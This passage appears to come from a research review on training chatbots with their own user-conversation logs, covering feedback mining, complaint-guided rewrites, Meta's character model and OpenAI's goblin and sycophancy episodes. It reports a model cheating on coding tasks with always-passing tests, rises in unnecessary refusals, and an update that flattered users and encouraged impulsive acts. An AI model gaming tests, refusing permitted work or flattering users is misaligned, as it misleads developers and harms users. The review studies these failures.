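Users of newer chatbots often give written feedback on replies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. After they dropped the non-English and offensive ones, 223 remained, and 77 of those contained feedback. Of the 101 pieces of feedback, 37 repeated or rephrased the request, 31 pointed out a mistake, 24 asked for clarification, and 9 were praise.

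To collect more feedback, they had the language model Mixtral quote each piece and label its type. A script discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, 43% of the feedback Mixtral extracted was correct, and it found 58% of the feedback present. It extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from 115,312 of the dataset's million conversations, or about 12% of them.

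Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 8,448 replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the tuned models' answers to the untuned ones' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. A control run suggests that selecting for praise added little. With the largest model, GPT-4 as judge preferred the version trained on praised replies to the untuned model 78% of the time, and a version trained on randomly chosen conversations 75% of the time. Most of the gain evidently came from learning to answer like a chatbot, which a base model can learn from almost any chat.

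Users also sometimes praise the wrong replies. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused. When they trained Vicuna to favour praised replies over criticised ones, its MT-Bench score hardly changed, but its score on WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24.

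A stronger warning comes from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares several ways of learning from WildFeedback. One is an existing method, SPIN, which trains a model to prefer logged replies that satisfied users to its own new replies. After one round of SPIN, the WildBench score of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights fell from 48.7 to 42.9, and after a second it fell to 37.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of satisfying replies had become stale. The replies may also have been worse than what Qwen could already write, as in the imitation experiment with Qwen3-4B, since a user in 2023 could be happy with a reply that a newer model would improve on.

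### Rewriting a reply after a complaint

A complaint often explains what was wrong, so it contains more information than a rating. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from ThoughtTrace's) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as "make them creative". Another 4.8% repeated a request without feedback, and 1.25% expressed approval. The rest opened a conversation or asked for something new. After the fifth exchange, repeated requests with feedback made up 83% of messages.

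Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, used the user's follow-up as feedback to write an improved version of its earlier reply. It was instructed not to make the reply much longer unless the user wanted that. Preference training then taught the model to favour the rewrite over the original. Each training example also included a short summary of the user's tastes that a model wrote from that person's other conversations. The data came from 1,268 users.

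The test used the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, compared each new reply with the one ChatGPT had originally given:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New attempts, without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Training on rewrites raised the first score by 19.5 points, but 13.8 of those points came without showing the model any complaint. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't involve a particular user's preferences, showing the complaint added only half a point. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

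The gains also relied on a reward model that Jin and colleagues had taken from elsewhere. They used it to discard rewrites that scored below the original, along with examples that looked unreliable. When the prompt included summaries of users' tastes, the gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with this filtering and 2.5 without it.

They also replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's before training, so that the model wouldn't learn from GPT text. This brings the experiment closer to a company training on its own model's output. But the users had complained about ChatGPT's replies, so some complaints presumably described faults that Llama's replies didn't have.

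Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from training on rewritten replies. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the log, write new replies to 20,000 WildChat conversations. They then fine-tuned Vicuna and the base model Mistral on the rewritten conversations, repeating each run five times.

| Training replies | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
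|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the rewrites worked best on MT-Bench's short questions and worst on WildBench's long, detailed ones. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows fully specified requests less faithfully. For example, if someone asks for a recipe and then adds that it should be vegetarian, the rewrite teaches the model to answer the first request with a vegetarian recipe.

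The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Jin and colleagues filtered the rewrites and trained on preference pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues had the models imitate every rewrite. When Jin and colleagues tried plain imitation of their preferred replies, it too did worse than preference training.

### Correcting a reply token by token

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to use the follow-up without writing a new reply at all. They show a model the conversation twice, once as it stood when the chatbot answered and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token yᵢ of the logged reply, they calculate

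Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the conversation up to the reply and o is the user's next message. Training makes the token more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO as the answer. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. Suppose the model would normally continue with "water" 60% of the time, but only 6% of the time once it has seen the objection. Then A, the log of the ratio of the second probability to the first, is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. Training therefore discourages "water", but leaves "YES" alone or reinforces it.

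They trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which gave about 50,000 replies with a follow-up, and repeated the run with 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The scores for Qwen3-8B were:

| Test | Before | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Coding and mathematics (Arena-Hard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
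| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest, but training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the same conversations had badly damaged it. The token-by-token method raised its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, although it lost 1.2 points on coding and mathematics.

The method affects quirks much as training on edited pairs does. If the user's next message has nothing to do with a habit, seeing that message hardly changes the probability of the words that express the habit, so training neither strengthens nor removes it. However, when the user moved on to an unrelated topic, the values were mostly near zero but occasionally slightly positive, as if a change of subject were mild approval. New requests make up about 40% of the messages in WildChat, so over many rounds even a small bias of this kind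 might reinforce whatever the old model wrote, though nobody has tested this.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the sum of the Aᵢ over a reply equals the user's reward for it minus a normalising term. If those assumptions hold, their method is another form of selection by users, and repeating it could narrow the model's range in the same way.

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) adds a running set of guesses about what the user prefers. Both versions of the model are given these guesses, but only one is also given the next message, and training moves the other version towards that one. The prompt then already contains part of what the user wants, which should make the correction easier to learn.

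### Replacing the logged reply

Developers can also keep the request and drop the old reply. In Jin and colleagues' other method, Llama generated 64 new replies to each request. A reward model scored them using the summary of the user's tastes, and preference training favoured the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. The trained model beat ChatGPT's original reply 51.3% of the time, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.9% to 77.9%. When the reward model scored replies without that summary, the figures were 47.9% and 77.0%. So nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain came from the reward model, and the log contributed mainly the requests and some information about the user.

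A reward model can also be trained on a log. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and trained a reward model to predict them. The reward model matched or beat conventional ones, improved as the number of users grew, and led to better results when used to train a chatbot. The log was fixed, and the main results concern accuracy and task performance rather than variety.

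Wang and colleagues' own method, DRIFT, starts from WildFeedback conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with a reply. The current model reads the complaint and writes a new reply, and preference training teaches it to favour the new reply over the logged one. The updated model then writes another set of replies for a second round. With about 11,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved on WildBench from 48.7 to 50.6 after the first round and 51.7 after the second. The 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.7% to 48.6% in the first round but fell to 45.3% in the second.

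Unusually, Wang and colleagues also examined the variety of the trained models' replies. They report that DRIFT covered more of the range of high-scoring answers than the competing methods, rather than concentrating on a few. This is encouraging, but the result covers only two rounds and only the variety among answers that a reward model scored highly.

DRIFT's pairs also have a built-in bias. The preferred reply always comes from the newest model and the rejected one from an older chatbot. Roe and colleagues saw implanted traits grow under nearly the same arrangement. If Qwen uses more headings than ChatGPT did, the preferred replies will tend to have more headings, whether or not any user complained that they were missing. Jin and colleagues' pairs avoid this problem because Llama wrote both replies.

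### Why a gain in one round is not enough

Very few of these experiments come near a repeated loop:

| Study | Use of the old replies | Rounds | Variety of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | Context for imitating people | One, plus feedback on a retrained bot | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Imitated | One | Not reported |
| Pang and colleagues | Used to train a classifier | One | Not reported |
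| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Imitated if praised | One | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Rewritten or replaced | One | Not reported |
| Jin and colleagues | Rewritten or replaced | One | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Rejected in favour of new replies | Two, on the same log | Broader than with other methods |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Corrected token by token | One on real logs | Not reported |

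A benchmark score can improve after one round of training even while a quirk is slowly spreading, as the "Great question!" tic did in its early rounds. If one of those rounds also made the explanations clearer, the score would go up and nobody would have a reason to look for the tic.

The benchmarks are also poor at revealing lost variety, because the judge sees only one reply to each request. Jin and colleagues measured variety only in the users' requests.

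A single round of selection among many candidates could change a model's output substantially. If a developer trained directly on the best of 64 replies, one round could in principle make a rare type of reply up to 64 times as common. The general guarantee from Ferbach and colleagues would then hold only if more than 98% of the training data were fresh. Preference training limits how far the model moves, so these figures aren't a forecast for Jin and colleagues' method.

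Some of the gains may not be repeatable either. ChatGPT wrote the replies that improved Llama-2, GPT-4o-mini wrote those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and Jin and colleagues relied on an outside reward model. These sources supplied information that the student model lacked. A company that keeps training on its own chatbot's logs will have less such information to use once the student has caught up, and will depend more on what its users contribute.

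A fixed log can't include users' corrections of the new model's faults. Hancock and colleagues found limited evidence that such corrections would help. Accuracy was 36.7% with a set of 40,000 answers to the bot's question that all concerned the original bot, and 37.1% with a set in which half concerned a retrained bot, a small but statistically significant gain. Jin and colleagues also expect major gains from a model that keeps learning after deployment, but they left that for future work.

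Kleine Buening and colleagues let a model keep learning while other language models played the users. Within 50 exchanges, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons judged by the preferences of a simulated user who wanted short, casual replies for beginners. In another run, they reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon dropped the style it had just learned. A habit that users object to can therefore disappear quickly. But these simulated users had definite preferences and reacted accordingly. Real users often say nothing about a habit they dislike, and they have no reason to complain about one they enjoy.

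## What developers report from deployed models

Few researchers outside the large companies can run the whole loop, because they need a chatbot with many users so they can log its conversations, train a new model on them, and then log the new model's conversations. Meta and OpenAI have each described a series of models, but neither set out to study the loop. Meta wanted people to chat more, and OpenAI wanted to know why its models kept mentioning goblins.

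### How Meta trains on its users' conversations

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta built for social chat. People on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create characters, and the model plays them. Meta developed seven versions before opening the product to the public in July 2024. It then deployed eight more by March 2025, roughly one every three to six weeks.

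The users produced far more conversation than Meta could train on, so Meta reduced each batch in three steps. It first removed material that failed privacy and safety checks. A small model then converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Meta dropped prompts that were very close to others. Finally, it sampled from the remainder to meet quotas. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% of the samples had to be first exchanges. Meta also balanced languages, regions, conversation lengths and users' apparent goals.

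These steps protect the variety of what people ask but can't protect the variety of answers to any one request. In the theory of unselected output, new prompts don't restore that variety of answers.

Meta did not use the logged replies as targets here. For each logged prompt x, it chose the most suitable model from a pool of candidates and had it write k replies. A reward model r scored them, and Meta kept the best reply y* only if

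r(x, y*) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. This is rejection sampling with a minimum standard. If no candidate wrote a good enough reply, the prompt dropped out of this part of the data, so the hardest requests may be underrepresented. The pool also included models with 405 billion weights that Meta never deployed in the product. The deployed model has 70 billion, so it learned partly from larger relatives as well as from its own predecessors.

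People contributed mainly by judging replies. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and these rankings were the main source of training data for the reward model. Annotators also rewrote some poor replies, which added human wording.

Training then started again from Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier Meta model. The fine-tuning mixture combined the selected replies with safety examples, examples of tool use, fixes for known failures and the data Meta had used to fine-tune Llama 3.1. A short stage of preference training and a longer stage of reinforcement learning followed. Because of the restart, one version's habits could pass to the next only through the data or the reward models. Using the same Llama data each time also helped keep the versions similar, although Meta doesn't disclose how much of the mixture it made up.

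In the reinforcement learning stage, the model read a logged conversation up to some point and wrote only the next reply. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of conversations, one with the latest version of the model and one with older versions. Training on the latest version's conversations led to 10.6% more of what they call engagement depth.

The reward models also went out of date. When annotators judged finished conversations, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with them on 72.5% of pairs from its newest batch, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, agreement on the later batches was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. If a developer kept using the same reward model through several generations, its choices would soon match annotators' preferences little better than chance.

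### Engagement in the eight public versions

Meta measured success by engagement in seven-day tests that gave some users the new version and others the current one. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a person used the product. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at least once. The last two columns of this table show how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, on prompts from the public and on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

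| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model, public prompts | Reward model, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
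| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of eight versions raised both the breadth and depth of engagement, but by their own figures, six did. Breadth fell in version 8, though by less than the margin of error, and depth fell in version 12. Both gains were statistically significant in four of the six.

Some of the gains had little to do with training on conversations. Meta added image generation in version 9, and in a separate test that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole gain for that version. In version 10 the model began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement.

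### What went wrong in version 12

Version 12 improved more than any other version on the reward model's scores for public prompts, but people who used it chatted less than people using the previous version. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had overfitted to the reward model. The chatbot had moved towards kinds of replies that the reward model had rarely been trained on and scored unreliably, so higher scores no longer meant that people liked the replies better.

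They responded with a rule that a new version should win no more than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. The table doesn't support that rule very well, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on public prompts and were among the most successful. Version 12 stands out more clearly for the gap between its two scores, which was 27 points, while the next largest was 11, for version 14. Nie and colleagues also treat a wide gap as a warning, and on this evidence it is a better warning than exceeding 65%, although a single failure isn't enough to set a threshold for either.

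The episode shows that developers who train on logs can miss problems if they judge a new model by the same kind of score that selected its training data. The reward model's comparisons on public prompts would have given no reason to hold back version 12. Meta learned of the problem from the drop on internal prompts and from users' behavior.

### The emoji test

Meta had trouble with replies that contained too many emojis. The reward model seemed the likely cause, since annotators might have favoured cheerful replies and the model might have learned to score emojis highly. To test this, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the reward model's input, so that adding an emoji to a reply could not change its score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

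The developers attribute the rise in emoji use to imitation, because the logged conversations used as prompts already contained emojis. If so, a new model can pick up an old model's habits from replies in its prompts, even when those replies are not training targets.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, however. The logged conversations were there from the first step, when the average was only 0.2, so something must have strengthened the habit during training. The reward model may have scored excited wording higher, and such wording tends to come with emojis. Under the covariance condition in the theory of selection, a trait can spread this way even if whoever selects the replies can't see it. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to replies that matched the tone of the conversation, so training made the chatbot imitate more closely.

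A second run that also removed the emojis from the conversations would help separate these explanations, but Nie and colleagues don't report one. Such a run would also need to distinguish the old model's emojis from the users', since a chatbot can pick up the style of both.

The test shows that hiding a quirk from the reward model isn't enough to stop the quirk from growing. Meta now cleans the logged conversations before using them as prompts.

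### Stock phrases and lists

The chatbot also overused certain expressions. Nie and colleagues give rates of 4.14% for "OMG", 3.3% for "LOL" and 3.2% for "mind blown". The model often repeated the same refusal, and 37% of its formatting marks were broken or unclosed. Meta wrote a program that removed or thinned out the phrases and repaired the formatting in both the fine-tuning data and the conversations used as prompts. Repetitive phrases in live conversations then fell by 60%.

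The 60% reduction in repetition is large, but two fifths of the repetition survived a filter aimed at known phrases. The reduction also doesn't identify where the phrases came from, because cleaning the data would help whether they spread from logged conversations, from replies that the reward model scored highly, or from the original Llama model.

To find such habits earlier, Meta tracks features of its training data, such as reply length, the number of emojis or the presence of a phrase like "I feel like". It compares these features between preferred and rejected replies, and between the candidates that rejection sampling keeps and discards. For example, if 6% of the kept replies contained "mind blown" but only 3% of the discarded ones did, selection would be making the phrase more common. Meta repeats these measurements on the model's own output after each stage of training. It also discards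 preference pairs in which the two replies differ too much in length or number of emojis.

This catches only features that someone thought to count, and developers can measure a growing habit without correcting it. In the detailed results, the share of replies containing a list rose from 1.2% in version 8 to 13.2% in versions 14 and 15. Average reply length fell from 68 tokens to 45 over the same period, so longer replies can't explain the increase. Nie and colleagues describe list use as fluctuating moderately and see this as healthy flexibility. They may be right, but a slowly spreading quirk would look much the same.

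They also call the process self-correcting, because unwanted behaviour that increased in one version usually decreased within a few more. For example, unnecessary refusals on internal prompts rose from 17% to 29% between versions 4 and 5, then fell to 22% by version 7. But they fell because people noticed them and changed the annotation and training data. Nothing in these results suggests that the loop would correct itself without people monitoring it.

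### Losses on standard tests

Training a model to be good company made it worse at some other things. This table compares Meta's starting model with the last version before the public launch and with version 14, the latest with a full set of benchmark results:

| Test | Llama 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
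| Advanced science (GPQA) | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

The losses in version 7 can't have come from large-scale training on public conversations, because the product hadn't launched yet. By version 14, after Meta had trained on such conversations for months, most scores had recovered at least partly. But scores on the two programming tests fell further, HumanEval slightly and MBPP by another 11 points. The MBPP decline more likely reflects changes in the data mixture than damage accumulating over generations, because MBPP had already fallen to 54.8% in version 5 and recovered, and every version restarted from Llama. It is therefore weak evidence that abilities fade when users' prompts rarely exercise them, even though few people ask a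 fictional character to write code.

### What Meta's report can't settle

Meta never trained a version without user conversations for comparison, so nobody can tell how much those conversations helped or hurt. It also changed the reinforcement learning method, the annotators' questions and the product between versions. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term growth in engagement did not come entirely from the models.

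Engagement can also stay high while variety falls. If every character gradually came to tell the same three jokes, each user might still enjoy them, and the model would pass a seven-day test. The report counts particular habits but doesn't test how much a version's answers to the same message differ.

Its results show that a company can run the loop through many versions without a collapse in engagement or general ability, at least when it restarts from the same base model, keeps old data in the mixture, hires annotators and intervenes whenever something goes wrong. They don't show which of these precautions were necessary.

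### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI noticed because users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

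With GPT-5.4 the habit became much more obvious, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model a standing instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Relative to their numbers, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the others:

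(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

To find the cause, OpenAI compared replies that models had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't for the same tasks. The reward that stood out was designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the replies that mentioned the creatures. No one had intended this, but playful metaphors earned a high reward, and some of them happened to involve goblins.

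OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instruction as in replies with it, though from a far lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The company also describes a feedback loop in which it reuses replies from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made goblins more common in those replies, fine-tuning on them could make the next model more likely to write about goblins, and that model's replies could then enter the data too. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found the same problem with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of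 frogs were legitimate.

The reused text came from training runs, in which a model practises on tasks the developer sets, not from conversations with users. Users' ratings weren't used to select it. Meta's method is the closest equivalent that uses logs. A model writes new replies to logged prompts, and a reward model selects among them. The same kind of loop could form there, since an accidental preference in the reward model would shape the examples that the next version imitates.

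OpenAI did not measure how much the reuse contributed. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy setting. Reuse could explain the increase, but the faulty reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, because the model began training before OpenAI had found the cause. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to remove the reward and then train the same model with and without the creature examples.

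OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses. For later training, it removed the faulty reward and filtered out data with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins and other listed creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

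An instruction like this leaves the habit in the model's weights, but it keeps most of the goblins out of users' conversations and so out of the logs. That would make the logs safer to train on, at least for this habit. Filtering can catch a word once developers know to look for it, but no single word identifies flattery or a fondness for a certain kind of argument.

### How a habit escapes its setting

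In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from WildChat's, studied OpenAI's puzzle with controlled experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on replies that always included the word "goblin", using the same system prompt for every example, then tested the models under other system prompts.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama's habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. It mentioned them in 60.1% of its replies under the training prompt and in 50.5%, on average, under others. When the training prompt instead described a playful mentor, which is close to OpenAI's Nerdy instruction, the habit stayed mostly within that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

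Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour in every setting. If the training prompt leaves the model close to its default state, training changes the default persona and the habit appears everywhere. If the prompt calls up a very different character, training mostly changes that character. To test this, they trained 120 models on four kinds of behaviour and measured how far each training prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default. The larger the shift, the more the behaviour was limited to its training prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

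On this account, the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models should have been fairly well contained. They may have spread because chatbots go through many stages of training, and earlier stages can affect how far later habits spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under a specific one. The sycophancy was much less confined to that prompt than it was without the first stage. The difference in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

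Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more widely than imitation does. In another experiment, Qwen learned to cheat on programming tasks by supplying its own test that always passed. It cheated on 49.8% of tasks under the training prompt and on 42% to 55% under three others, one of which explicitly prohibited cheating. Cheating earned much more reward than mentioning goblins did, so the two habits are only loosely comparable.

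Developers can use an older model's replies to keep a newly trained habit from spreading to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues had the original model answer prompts without any system prompt and mixed those answers into the goblin training. Llama still mentioned goblins in 64.7% of replies under the training prompt, but the average under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 5.4%. The old answers in effect trained the new model to keep the old one's default behavior, and they would presumably preserve its other quirks just as well.

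### Thumbs-up data and flattery

Unlike in the goblin story, users had a direct role in an episode a year earlier. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

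The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison without the ratings. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

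Meta's experience suggests how thumbs-up data can reward flattery even if users don't rate replies for being flattering. Nie and colleagues trained small models to predict several user signals and found that people usually gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Thanks and good wishes are common there, so a model trained on those ratings learned to score flattering language highly. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model favoured long replies over questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible.

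Two further biases came from the conversation around the reply. The proportion of positive to negative ratings varied by type of conversation, for example between romantic role play and requests for images, so the predictor could do well by recognising the type without judging the reply. The predictor also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Because of these biases, Meta did not use the predicted signals as a direct target for reinforcement learning. It used only two of them, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance of a user reply within ten minutes, as additional scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. This limits the harm but doesn't remove the bias, since replies that score well on a flawed signal are still more likely to become training examples. Pang and colleagues had found a similar problem with BlenderBot, where choosing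 replies that people were likely to answer made the chatbot more controversial.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial was not an independent check on the ratings, because people who give a thumbs-up to agreeable replies are likely to prefer a more agreeable model in a trial too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update because of the users' response. It has since said that this was the wrong decision.

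The episode shows how much one round of training can change a model when user ratings are weighted too heavily. Because it covers a single update, it isn't evidence that sycophancy builds up over generations. The change was also abrupt enough for people to notice within days, unlike a quirk that spreads slowly.

A model's conversations can also stay in the logs after the developer withdraws the model. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT wrote replies for several days, and these may have entered the logs, some with a thumbs-up from a flattered user. OpenAI has not said whether it excluded those days from later training data.

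### Models that take another model's name

A chatbot sometimes claims to be another company's product, which can be a sign that its training data contained that product's replies. The best-documented case is xAI's chatbot Grok. In December 2023, The Hindu reported that Grok had refused a request, citing OpenAI's policy, and according to The Daily Dot it also told a user to report problems to OpenAI's support address. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that the company had accidentally picked some up while training on web data.

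One developer has described how another model's text got into its chatbot, but gave no measurements. The text came from the web rather than from a conversation log, where labels would have made the other model's replies easier to remove.

If a model gives the wrong name for itself and its developer hasn't explained why, the name is only weak evidence that the model was trained on another model's text. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that about 26% misidentified themselves. The models' outputs differed clearly, so they concluded that the confused models were making things up, not copying one another. Comparing outputs is a good way to detect a relabelled copy of an existing model, but it is less suited to detecting a model that learned from some of another's text. A small number of ChatGPT replies might teach a model the wrong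 name without making its writing similar to ChatGPT's overall.

A model can also learn a name from text that people wrote. Li and colleagues list cases in which GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could have learned this from its predecessors' replies or from the many articles about them that were online before it existed. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to confuse models about their identity, and the models that gave the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies' chatbots produce a lot of text, and people also write about them more than about most other chatbots.

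A model can learn from another model's text without misidentifying itself as that model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that some web pages in its base model's training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. It said it had not deliberately added synthetic data, but that the base model might have acquired knowledge from other models this way.

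Models seem to misidentify themselves less often in ordinary use than they once did. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. They gave a wrong identity in four and refused to answer in the other two. This doesn't mean newer models learn less from other models' text. As Li and colleagues point out, developers have to teach a model its identity. They can do that with examples that state the right name, but those examples don't change any other habits the model picked up.
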